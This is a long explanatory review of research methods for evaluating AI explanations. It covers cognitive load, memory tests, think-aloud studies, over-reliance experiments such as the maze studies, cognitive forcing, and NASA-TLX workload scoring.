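# Cognitive load, memorability and think-aloud studies in evaluating how people use AI explanations

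## What an explanation asks of its reader, and how studies test it

An AI explanation is information that a person sees about how or why an AI system produced an output. For example, a system that predicts house prices might show a table beside its prediction for one house. The table lists the number of bathrooms, the living area, a quality grade and the age of the house, and multiplies the value of each attribute by a factor. This house has 1.75 bathrooms and the factor for bathrooms is $17,000, so the bathrooms add about $30,000 to the price, whereas three bathrooms would add $51,000. The four products, plus a fixed amount labelled "adjustment", sum to an estimate of what the AI system will predict.

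The table comes from Bo, Hao and Lim's *Incremental XAI* (2024), a study of how to make such explanations easier to remember. Each part of the table is simple, but to use it on another house, a reader has to do four multiplications and keep a running total. Once the table is off the screen, the reader also has to remember the factors. If people can't spare that effort, or can't remember the factors when they need them, the explanation doesn't help them, however accurate it is.

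### Weights, rules and examples

The factors in the table are weights, numbers that show how much each attribute raises or lowers the output. A rule-based explanation gives conditions instead, such as "if the living area is at least 2,500 square feet and the grade is at least 9, the price is high". Designers often draw rules as a decision tree, a branching diagram that the reader follows one question at a time. According to *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), weights show which attributes matter more, while rules give the threshold at which the result changes. Readers can work out a threshold from the weights, but they have to do the algebra.

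Example-based explanations leave more of the work to the reader. They present cases that the AI system treats as similar, and the reader infers what the cases have in common. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) built explanations for a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. One explanation showed four photographs of similar plates. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, from which a reader could reason to the answer.

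An explanation can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single case. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the reasons for rejecting a particular loan as an example of a local explanation. The house table is global, since the same $17,000 applies to every house. Bo and colleagues also illustrate a local table for a house that again has 1.75 bathrooms. Its bathroom factor is minus $2,200, so the bathrooms take $3,800 off the price, yet the table's total comes within a tenth of one percent of the AI system's prediction of $336,000. The factors in this table describe only houses much like this one, so a reader should not apply them to a mansion.

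Researchers call that closeness faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the AI system actually does. Faithfulness is in question because many explanations are surrogates, which are simpler models trained to imitate the original. If the AI system predicts ŷ and the table's total is ỹ, the gap |ỹ − ŷ| measures how unfaithful the table is for that house. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also treats faithfulness as an approximation error for any explanation that can reproduce the model's output. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. If the house sells for $280,000, a table that totals $336,000 is still faithful as long as it matches the system's mistaken prediction.

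### Working memory and cognitive load

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, puts its duration at about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing the contents. George Miller estimated its capacity at seven chunks, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later revised this to four, give or take one. A chunk is anything the person can treat as one unit because of knowledge already in long-term memory. For someone new to the house table, four factors and an adjustment take up about five chunks, not counting any arithmetic.

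Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on this limited workspace. John Sweller and his colleagues developed cognitive load theory for teaching. Its central idea is that the number of items matters less than whether a person has to handle them together. In *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) use two tasks to illustrate this property, which they call element interactivity. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements takes a long time, but a student can learn the symbol for sodium without knowing the one for chlorine. Solving 3x = 9 involves only 15 symbols over three lines of working, but a novice can't make sense of them one at a time.

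The house table makes both kinds of demand. Remembering its factors is like learning the chemical symbols, because the factor for bathrooms doesn't depend on the factor for age. Applying them is more like solving the equation, because the reader has to hold a running total while working out the next product. So a person may remember every factor but be unable to work out a price, or follow the arithmetic easily with the table in view but remember none of the factors an hour later.

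Sweller's theory separates the load that comes from the material itself, called intrinsic load, from the load that comes from how someone has presented it, called extraneous load. Suppose a designer puts the factors on one screen and the values of the house on another. The calculation is the same, but the reader now has to carry each number across. That is extraneous load, and a better layout removes it. Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues (2018), in *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, treat the two as adding up, so a bad layout uses capacity that the reader needed for the explanation. (Older accounts count a third type, germane load. Kirschner and colleagues leave it out of the sum, because it refers to the working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic load.)

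Load also depends on the reader. An estate agent who thinks in prices per square foot may take in a whole row of the table as one familiar fact, while a first-time buyer sees three unrelated numbers. So a study run on students doesn't establish how much load the same explanation would place on professionals.

Cognitive load theory needs some care when it moves from the classroom to an interface. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, which applies the theory to software, treats intrinsic load as fixed unless the product or the user's knowledge changes. That exception is broad for AI explanations, because a designer can drop the age of the house from the table, while a teacher can't drop a term from an equation to make it easier. Dropping the age lowers the load, but it also reduces how much the explanation conveys about the AI system. Counting the parts of an explanation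 isn't enough to judge its load either. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that one example can contain far more information than one attribute, so four similar houses and four weights may take very different amounts of reading.

Memorability is how well people can recall or apply an explanation once it is no longer in view, and it matters how a study tests it. *Memory and Self* distinguishes free recall, in which a person produces the information without help, from cued recall, in which an outside hint helps, and from recognition, in which the person picks the right item from among similar ones. For the house table, writing down the attributes and factors on a blank page would be free recall, doing so with the attribute names already printed would be cued recall, and choosing $17,000 from a list of four amounts would be recognition. Recognition is usually the easiest of the three because the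 person only has to identify the answer, but someone who has to price a house from memory has no list to choose from.

### Why a more faithful explanation often has more parts

With one factor per attribute, the explanation is a weighted sum:

ỹ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

where each x is a value, each w is a factor and b is the adjustment. Under this formula an extra bathroom adds the same amount to a cottage and to a mansion. If the AI system in fact prices bathrooms differently in the two, no single factor can be right for both.

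The obvious fix is to add a second set of factors. In one version of the table, Bo and colleagues value a bathroom at $16,000 in houses under 2,500 square feet and at $57,000 in larger ones. This explanation can match the AI system more closely, but it has twice as many factors. In general, a table with n factors for each of k groups of houses has kn factors. A local explanation has only n factors, but every house may need its own set, so understanding N houses this way could require Nn factors. With four factors per set, the single global table has 4 factors, the table with two groups has 8, and local explanations of a hundred houses have up to 400.

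Someone looking at a single house with the table on the screen has no more to read in a local explanation than in the global one. But building a general picture from local explanations means remembering more, because the factors change from house to house. Whether local explanations count as simple therefore depends on what people need them for.

This trade-off does not always apply. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) requires an explanation to make sense to people and to reflect the model accurately, and some models allow both. If the AI system is a small decision tree, people can understand the whole tree, and the tree is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself. Bo and colleagues chose not to use a dataset of New York house prices that earlier researchers had used, because one linear formula already predicted those prices very well. The trade-off arises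 when the AI system is too complicated for its users to hold in mind, which is usually why they want an explanation.

### Explanations in words

Language models now write many explanations. Some are short justifications of an answer. Others are reasoning traces (also called chain-of-thought), the step-by-step working that a model produces on the way to its answer. Such text can be hard to follow, even though prose looks easier than a table of factors. Participants consulted for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that reasoning traces were too long, repetitive and badly structured to give a clear picture.

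Faithfulness is also harder to check in text, which has no total to compare with the AI system's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation may leave out whatever drove the answer. Length alone doesn't make an explanation more faithful, because a second paragraph may only be more persuasive, whereas a second set of factors is there to close a measured gap. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Researchers already used this kind of test for weights and rules.

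### Predicting the AI system, and deciding with its help

In forward simulation, a person predicts what the AI system will output for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, a person changes a case so that the output changes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues let people alter only one attribute and told them to change it as little as possible.

Studies use the term "counterfactual simulation" in two ways. It can mean finding a change to the input that alters the model's output, or predicting the output after someone else has changed the input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, edited the cases themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because this was easier to run in quantity than asking people to invent edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does the same for language models. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered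 question, and predicts the new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The two versions test different skills, so their scores aren't comparable.

It is easy to build a simulation test that people can pass without understanding the AI system. If the explanation includes the system's output, people can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal's forward test avoids this by testing people on different cases from the ones explained, while Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid the prediction in the explanation. If the system is usually right, people can also score well by working out the true answer, so Hase and Bansal balanced the cases their model got right against those it got wrong.

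An explanation's faithfulness also affects the scores. A person can apply the house table correctly and still miss the AI system's prediction because the table's total differs from it. Comparing people's answers with the explanation's estimate (ỹ) as well as the AI system's prediction (ŷ) helps distinguish a confusing explanation from an unfaithful one.

Supported understanding is accuracy in forward simulation with the explanation in view, and sustained understanding is accuracy after the researcher has removed it. For sustained understanding, people have to both remember the factors and use them.

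All of these are proxy tasks. A proxy task stands in for the decision that people would really make, and hardly anyone outside a study needs to guess what an AI system will say. They need to decide what to offer for a house. Buçinca and colleagues set up both versions with the same plates of food. In the proxy task, participants learned the true fat content and had to say what the AI would decide. In the actual decision task they judged the fat content for themselves, with the AI's recommendation and explanation to help. The proxy task forces people to attend to the explanation. In the decision task they may ignore it, and someone short of time or patience has every reason to. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy tasks" for something else, evaluations that involve no people at all.)

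Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, shows up only in the decision task. In the earlier example, the system prices a house at $336,000 when it is worth $280,000. The correct answer in forward simulation is $336,000, but a buyer who offers that much because of the system's estimate has over-relied on it. A simulation test also misses the opposite failure, rejecting output that is right. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the type of evaluation should match the claim, a high simulation score supports a claim about understanding the AI system, but not one about better decisions.

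### Formative and summative studies

A formative study is small and usually qualitative, and it looks for problems and ideas while a design can still change. A summative study is a larger, controlled test of whether the finished design works. Researchers who study explanations usually skip the formative stage. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) surveyed 53 papers that involved people in some way. About 85% of the papers involved people in evaluating the system, but only 28% involved them at the start, to find out what users needed.

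Formative studies often rely on think-aloud, in which people say what they are thinking while they do a task. A researcher who listens to someone pricing a house might learn that the person never looked at the factors and guessed from the living area alone, which a score would not show. But talking can change how people do the task, and a change caused by the method of observation is called reactivity.

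Researchers can then analyse the recordings using thematic analysis, a family of methods for labelling passages of text with codes and building the codes into themes. For example, one participant's "wait, which set of numbers is for big houses?" might get the code "mixes up the two sets", which might join others in a theme about what people lose track of when an explanation has several parts.

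## How effort decides whether an explanation helps

A house buyer who sees an AI system's estimate beside a table of factors can accept the estimate without reading the table, use the table to check it, or ignore the system and price the house alone. Accepting takes no effort. Checking takes four multiplications and some thought about whether the factors make sense. Pricing the house alone might take an afternoon of looking up recent sales.

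Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose between these options by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. They were responding to a series of discouraging experiments, in which people who saw explanations accepted wrong outputs about as often as people who saw only the output, and sometimes more often. On their account, people were being fairly sensible, because checking the explanations took about as much work as doing the task, so there was little point in reading them. Another interpretation is that people were biased by the explanations, which made the system look competent and so led them to trust it more.

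### The three options as a calculation

The account comes in words, but it is easy to write down. Suppose that a right answer is worth R to the person, that each option has some chance p of producing one, and that c is the effort it takes:

- accept unread: p(accept) × R
- check the explanation: p(check) × R − c(check)
- do the task alone: p(alone) × R − c(alone)

Checking the AI's answer is better than simply accepting it when the improvement in accuracy, multiplied by R, is greater than c(check). If someone thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and that checking would catch every mistake, checking is worth at most a fifth of R, so an explanation that takes more effort than that isn't worth reading.

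Without an explanation, people usually have to redo the task to check an answer, so c(check) is about the same as c(alone). A good explanation makes c(check) smaller than c(alone). In an easy task it can't save much effort, because both are already small. In a hard task it can save a lot, provided the explanation is easy to follow. If it isn't, checking the answer and doing the task alone both take a lot of effort, and many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this happened in earlier experiments with photographs of food, where adding up the calories of the listed ingredients was about as hard as judging the whole plate.

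The account is hard to test because nobody can see how burdensome another person finds the effort or what they expect to gain from it. If researchers can choose their assumptions about the burden after seeing a result, almost any result will fit, so a fair test has to set the burden beforehand.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes for this because they could make a maze harder without changing anything else about the task. Participants had to pick the true exit from four possible ones, and a simulated AI suggested an answer. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Some participants also saw a highlighted line showing the AI's path from the start to its suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could catch the mistake.

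The simulated AI was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. This similarity is worth copying because if an AI is much better than the participants, they will score well by accepting everything it suggests, and a rise in accuracy may only mean that the explanation made them more compliant. Having four exits also makes guessing less likely to be mistaken for over-reliance. A person who guesses will match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, compared with 50% if there were only two options.

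The five experiments involved 731 people recruited through the site Prolific. They practised with feedback on their answers, then did the test mazes without it. In the first experiment, 170 people saw only the suggested exit and another 170 also saw the highlighted path. Half of each group did 30 easy and medium mazes, six of them with wrong suggestions, while the other half did 15 hard ones. The second experiment added 170 people who received the path in words ("left, up, right, up") and had to trace it onto the maze. In the fourth, 114 people did hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

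The table compares over-reliance between pairs of conditions. A positive number means more over-reliance in the condition named first. The numbers are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, so their direction and whether the interval excludes zero matter more than their size.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
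| No explanation vs highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path vs highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| One-cent bonus vs 50-cent bonus | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

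The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, and again in the fourth experiment with new participants. In an unplanned analysis, it also raised accuracy there. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium mazes but didn't find a clear one.

The comparison with the written path is the most informative, because both versions contain the same steps and differ only in how much effort they take to use. People who got the written path over-relied about as much as people with no explanation. One flaw in the design is that the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, since all 170 people in the written group joined later. Pay also had the expected effect. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, perfect checking would earn an extra 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

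The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker than it first looks. The interval for the effect in easy mazes includes 1.74, the effect in hard mazes. People over-relied on the AI much less in easy mazes to begin with, which left few mistakes for an explanation to prevent. The path may therefore have made a difference in easy mazes that was too small or too rare for the experiment to detect.

In the third experiment, the researchers made the AI's mistakes as obvious as they could. For 16 new participants the path stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer, but with only 15 people, that result is still compatible with about one person in five occasionally accepting one. An AI system that can mark where its path breaks the rules could presumably correct the path instead, so few real products could offer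 such an explanation.

The fifth experiment measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Each of 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for a maze with an explanation as well. The lower offer started at 50 and moved up or down over five choices, towards the point where the person had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one (10 to 28). Nineteen credits were worth only about two cents, but people paid more for the explanations that saved them more work. The account predicts this pattern, whereas a simple bias towards trusting explanations does not.

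### Decisions without a visible mistake

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that a line through a wall in a maze is an unusually easy error to spot. Their explanations were perfect, whereas many real ones show only roughly which inputs mattered and don't tell the reader whether the output is right. A table of factors can faithfully reproduce a mistaken price of $336,000 without any obvious sign of the error. Studies of hard decisions with these more ordinary explanations have produced much less clear results.

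In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications, each with 11 attributes. Few participants knew anything about lending. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy, and four other groups also saw one type of explanation: three similar past applications, a bar chart of weights, a rule, or three counterfactuals, which were altered versions of the application that would have changed the AI's decision. The AI was right on 83% of its test data, but the researchers chose the eight loans so that it was right on only five.

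The paper's main claim is that counterfactuals were harder to understand but raised accuracy. The first part is sound, since participants rated them as harder to understand than the weights (p = .015). The second part is less certain. Counterfactuals raised the odds of a correct decision by about 48% (p = .0149), but this result missed the .01 threshold that Cau and Spano had set in advance because they were testing several hypotheses. The weights, which the paper describes as not improving accuracy, raised the odds by about 40% (p = .035). No two conditions differed significantly when compared directly, so there is very little evidence that counterfactuals improved accuracy more than the weights did.

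In a further, exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano let the effect of counterfactuals vary with whether the AI was right. The coefficient for counterfactuals was 0.87 (p = .0015), with an adjustment of −0.84 (p = .013) for correct predictions. On the usual reading, 0.87 is the effect for loans on which the AI was wrong, and the sum of the two numbers, 0.03, is the effect for loans on which it was right. That would mean that counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. Cau and Spano instead interpret the negative adjustment as a sign that counterfactuals can confuse people when the AI is right. Either interpretation would need to be tested in a new experiment, planned for the purpose, before it could be relied on.

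Participants also rated decisions as less difficult with counterfactuals when the AI was right (p = .0009). So an explanation can be hard to understand and still make a decision feel easier. Similar past applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or rated difficulty, even though their layout was almost the same, with three rows and the differing values highlighted. This may be because a counterfactual shows what the decision depended on, whereas readers of three similar cases have to work that out.

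The AI's stated confidence had a far larger effect than any explanation. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people would agree with the AI, and it made the loan decisions feel easier. This fits the cost-benefit account, because a high confidence figure is quick to read and makes accepting the prediction seem more likely to turn out well. But in this set of loans, the AI was right on only two of its four high-confidence predictions and on three of its four low-confidence ones, so people saved effort where the AI was wrong more often.

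Professionals might handle such information better. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images alone, then four sets of ten with an AI system that was 81% accurate. In the first of these four sets, they saw only the AI's diagnosis. The later sets added, one at a time, the probability of each diagnosis, the suspected location of the tumour, and areas of high and low confidence within that location.

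The extra information didn't make the work feel more demanding. Ratings of mental demand on a five-point scale were 0.04, 0.18 and 0.11 points lower than with the diagnosis alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Stress rose by 0.39 points (p = .015) when the tumour's location first appeared, but by only 0.21 points (p = .185) in the last and most detailed set. All 28 clinicians saw the sets in the same order, so practice and tiredness may account for some of these results.

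The published analysis doesn't show whether the explanations improved diagnosis, because it relates accuracy to the AI's confidence and not to the level of explanation. Rezaeian and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when the AI was highly confident (p = .020), and suggest over-reliance as the cause. In the same analysis, a much larger drop of 8.7 points at low confidence was far from significant (p = .675). These figures are hard to reconcile, and it would be unwise to rely on either. Rezaeian and colleagues also state in the abstract that high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase was not significant (p = .169). The results for low confidence are more convincing: clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer over the image, so an easily read signal helped them decide where to put their effort.

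### When more detail is worth reading

People often say they want more detail. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) showed 32 people explanations of an AI system's training data. Detailed versions increased cognitive load, but participants preferred them and rated the system's fairness and their own trust and understanding more highly. Anik and Bunt also tried progressive disclosure, which hides details until the user asks for them. It made people feel they had learned more but did not effectively reduce cognitive load.

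The researchers asked these participants to critique the system, so they had a good reason to read the document. A loan officer with a queue of applications has a different task and may find the same document useless. The study also measured what people thought of the system, not whether they made better decisions with it, and the loan study shows that these don't always match.

Long written explanations seem most likely to overwhelm people with detail. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) addresses the length of language models' reasoning traces. One small model averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on mathematical questions. The paper's tool, also called ReTrace, uses a second language model to divide a trace into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and revising it, and settling on an answer. It shows a one-sentence summary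 of each phase, either in blocks that fill the screen or along a timeline. The reader can click through to smaller steps and then to the original text.

Felder and colleagues began by showing early versions to four experts, who all read the summaries first and opened only the parts they wanted. The researchers dropped a third design, a diagram of linked nodes, because crossing lines made long traces harder to follow. In the main study, 18 people from varied backgrounds used both remaining designs and the raw text, on traces about a history passage, an arithmetic problem and a logic puzzle. They understood the model's reasoning more accurately with either design than with the raw text, and reported less effort.

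ReTrace changes what people read first, but keeps the whole trace available to anyone who clicks far enough. The raw text it was compared with had no summaries, so the study doesn't show whether the layout helped or whether the summaries alone would have done as well. A comparison with the same summaries in plain text would settle that. The summaries also add a risk, because the second model may misdescribe the trace, and the trace itself may not match what produced the answer. People can also understand a trace without noticing that its conclusion is wrong.

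The amount of detail is a poor guide to which explanations help. The written and highlighted paths contained the same steps, and the counterfactuals took up the same three rows as the similar past applications. Detail helped when it replaced work the reader would otherwise have had to do, such as searching a large maze or finding the turning points in a long trace. It did not help when the reader had to do new work to connect it to the decision, such as tracing written directions onto a maze square by square. The location of a tumour may fall between these cases, because it saves a radiologist a search but adds a second claim to judge.

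Differences between readers have been harder to establish. *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, by Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues, tested whether people with more working memory want more explanation, as they might if explanations are easier for them to process. The 215 participants memorised the positions of numbers on a grid, then rated how important it was to understand an AI system in three imagined situations. Working memory was unrelated to the ratings in all three. The situation mattered more. Participants thought it more important to understand a system that checks for skin cancer or sets the price of car insurance than one that selects posts for a social media feed. That fits the benefit side of the account, although it concerns what people say they want. The study didn't give anyone an explanation to use, so it didn't test whether working memory affects how well people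 use one.

Researchers have also looked at need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear sign that it changed the effect of explanations in hard mazes, and Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy (p = .78) or difficulty (p = .47) between people who scored high and low on it. Both tasks were demanding, so perhaps even people who enjoy effortful thinking did not want to think any harder.

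### A theory of gradual depletion

The cost-benefit account treats each decision separately, but in practice people read one explanation after another, and the tenth may feel like more effort than the first. In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) theorise that explanations prompt people to question their own judgement ("the AI considered something I didn't"), that this uses up working memory, and that people gradually lose their sense of control over the decision. In their theory, people stop engaging when that sense falls low enough.

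The theory represents the sense of control at time t as a quantity A that drifts and fluctuates:

dA = μ(I) A dt + σ A dW

Here I is the amount of information that the person receives, the last term is random variation in attention, and μ is the drift, which depends on the information:

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

With little information, the drift is positive and the sense of control holds up. With the values Margondai and Mouloua use (μ₀ = 0.10, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.01), the drift turns negative above I = 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 5. At I = 4 the drift is −0.26, and the equations predict that an average person will disengage after about 25 minutes. The theory gives people with more working memory a lower threshold for giving up, so they last longer. The resulting design advice is to explain a lot while people are fresh and cut back as they tire.

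No human data support the theory yet. Margondai and Mouloua describe their simulations as validation, but they generated the simulated people from the same equations they were testing, so the close match shows only that the algebra and the code agree. They also chose the values of β and γ to reproduce a pattern in which moderate explanation works best, so the model isn't independent evidence for that pattern. Even within the model, the best amount of explanation is uncertain. They report that decision quality peaks at I = 2, but their formula for quality, with the published value, peaks at about 3.5.

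The theory can be tested, and Margondai and Mouloua say an experiment is under way. A test would have to measure people's sense of control repeatedly during a session while varying how much explanation they get. Existing studies offer the theory little support. Mental demand didn't rise as clinicians received more information, and Anik and Bunt's participants preferred the heavier explanations. But neither study measured whether people gave up.

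### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer unread. Cognitive forcing does this by adding steps to an interface that make people think first. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. An interface for AI advice might make people wait for the explanation, or ask for their own answer first.

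In an influential early test, published in 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people change the ingredients of a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, forcing reduced over-reliance on wrong advice but also made people follow right advice less often. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. One would expect them to follow right advice less often when a step makes advice harder to accept without making it easier to check.

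That experiment involved a single recommendation at a time. Many AI systems now write a plan before carrying it out, and a user may have to review several steps and a long draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on such plans by having 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through a forcing step if their group had one, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted participants as over-relying if they accepted a faulty plan or draft in their feedback.

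One group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that imagined a failure. The difference between those two was significant but small (p = .008, Cramér's V = 0.19), and neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked "Proceed". So the abstract's statement that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is true when the forcing steps are compared with each other, but this comparison doesn't show that forcing reduces over-reliance more than having no exercise at all.

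A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, adds to the uncertainty. In the printed results, looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no forcing (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002), the opposite of the main result. The printed results also show more accurate feedback on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show less. These two reversals suggest that someone coded accurate answers as inaccurate. If so, looking for assumptions improved the odds of accurate feedback, and this would be the only significant evidence in the paper that a forcing step beat no forcing at all. Until the researchers clear this up, a designer shouldn't rely on the result in either direction.

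Forcing didn't noticeably increase overall load, which was similar in all four groups (p = .39). People rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful for giving feedback, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Much as in 2021, people's opinions of a forcing step were a poor indication of whether it worked.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran think-aloud interviews with 12 other people, which suggest how forcing changes what people read. Unprompted, only four of the 12 began with the plan, while five went to the draft first and three consulted the plan only occasionally. Both exercises sent people back to steps they had skipped, and often to the source material. One participant, who had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it, looked for assumptions and noticed that the plan relied on information missing from the source. Another said the question about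 failure "interrupted my thought process".

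## Measuring the cognitive load of an explanation

As an AI system gave 28 clinicians more information, they reported no rise in mental demand on a single five-point question. The extra information may have been easy to take in, the clinicians may have ignored it, or the question may have been too coarse to pick up a difference. Only a second measure could distinguish these possibilities, and every measure of cognitive load can mislead in its own way.

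Cognitive load is hard to measure partly because the load a task imposes is different from the effort a person puts in. *Measurement of Cognitive Load in Instructional Research* (Paas, Adam and colleagues, 1994) treats these as two dimensions of cognitive load and performance as a third. A table of 40 factors imposes a heavy load, but someone who opens it and immediately closes it puts in very little effort. Someone else may work twice as hard with a bad explanation as with a good one and get the same number of answers right, so measuring only accuracy would miss the difference in effort.

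### Asking people how hard it was

The easiest measure to collect is the answer to a single question. In the best-known version, by Fred Paas, people rate how much mental effort they invested in a task after finishing it, from 1 ("very, very low mental effort") to 9 ("very, very high mental effort").

Paas and colleagues assessed the scale with data from two studies of teaching methods. In one, 42 students worked through statistics problems, and their average rating rose from 2.4 for the practice problems to 4.4 for the test problems that differed most from them. The ratings were also consistent from one problem to another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.90 in that study and 0.82 in the other. This is limited evidence for the scale, because alpha would also be high if one student marked every problem 7 and another marked every problem 3, even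 though the ratings would not distinguish one problem from another. People use the scale differently, so comparing one person's ratings of two explanations is safer than comparing ratings from different people.

It also matters when people give the rating. Van Gog, Kirschner and colleagues (2012), in *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement*, gave 87 secondary school students six puzzles about days of the week, three easy and three hard. Students who rated each puzzle as they finished it gave an average of 3.75. Those who gave one rating at the end averaged 5.23, close to the 5.47 that the first group gave the hard puzzles alone. The order of the puzzles made no difference, so the students were not just remembering the last one. When another 39 students rated both ways, the gap was smaller (3.99 against 4.87). So if people price 20 houses and then give one rating, it probably describes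 the hardest few. Van Gog and colleagues recommend a rating after every task, which also shows the researcher which houses were hard to price.

A single rating doesn't show what the effort was for. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is meant to show this through six separate ratings. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s, and its use has since spread from aviation to healthcare and software. People mark each rating on a line with 20 intervals, which is scored from 0 to 100. Three ratings cover the task's mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand (time pressure), and the other three cover the person's effort, performance and frustration.

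NASA's manual includes a second step. People see all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and choose from each pair the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight. Suppose that someone has just priced a house from a table on a screen:

| Scale | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
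| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Temporal demand | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 965 |

The overall score is 965 ÷ 15, or about 64. Many researchers skip the 15 choices and take the plain average, called the raw TLX, which here is 300 ÷ 6, or 50. The two scores differ mainly because physical demand, which hardly matters to someone sitting at a screen, gets a sixth of the weight in the raw score and none in the weighted one.

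Real scores can differ just as much. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, had people read a chart, fill in one version of the questionnaire, and then rate the workload of filling it in. For the seven people who did the full version, the weighted score was 65.29, while the same ratings gave a raw score of 51.81. A score of 65 in one paper and 52 in another may therefore reflect the same experience. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the ten people who did the raw version, and was more frustrating (a median of 70 against 40), but the groups are too small to give more than a rough idea of these differences. Hart reviewed 29 comparisons of the two versions and found the raw one sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same. Either version is defensible if researchers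 use it consistently and report which one they used.

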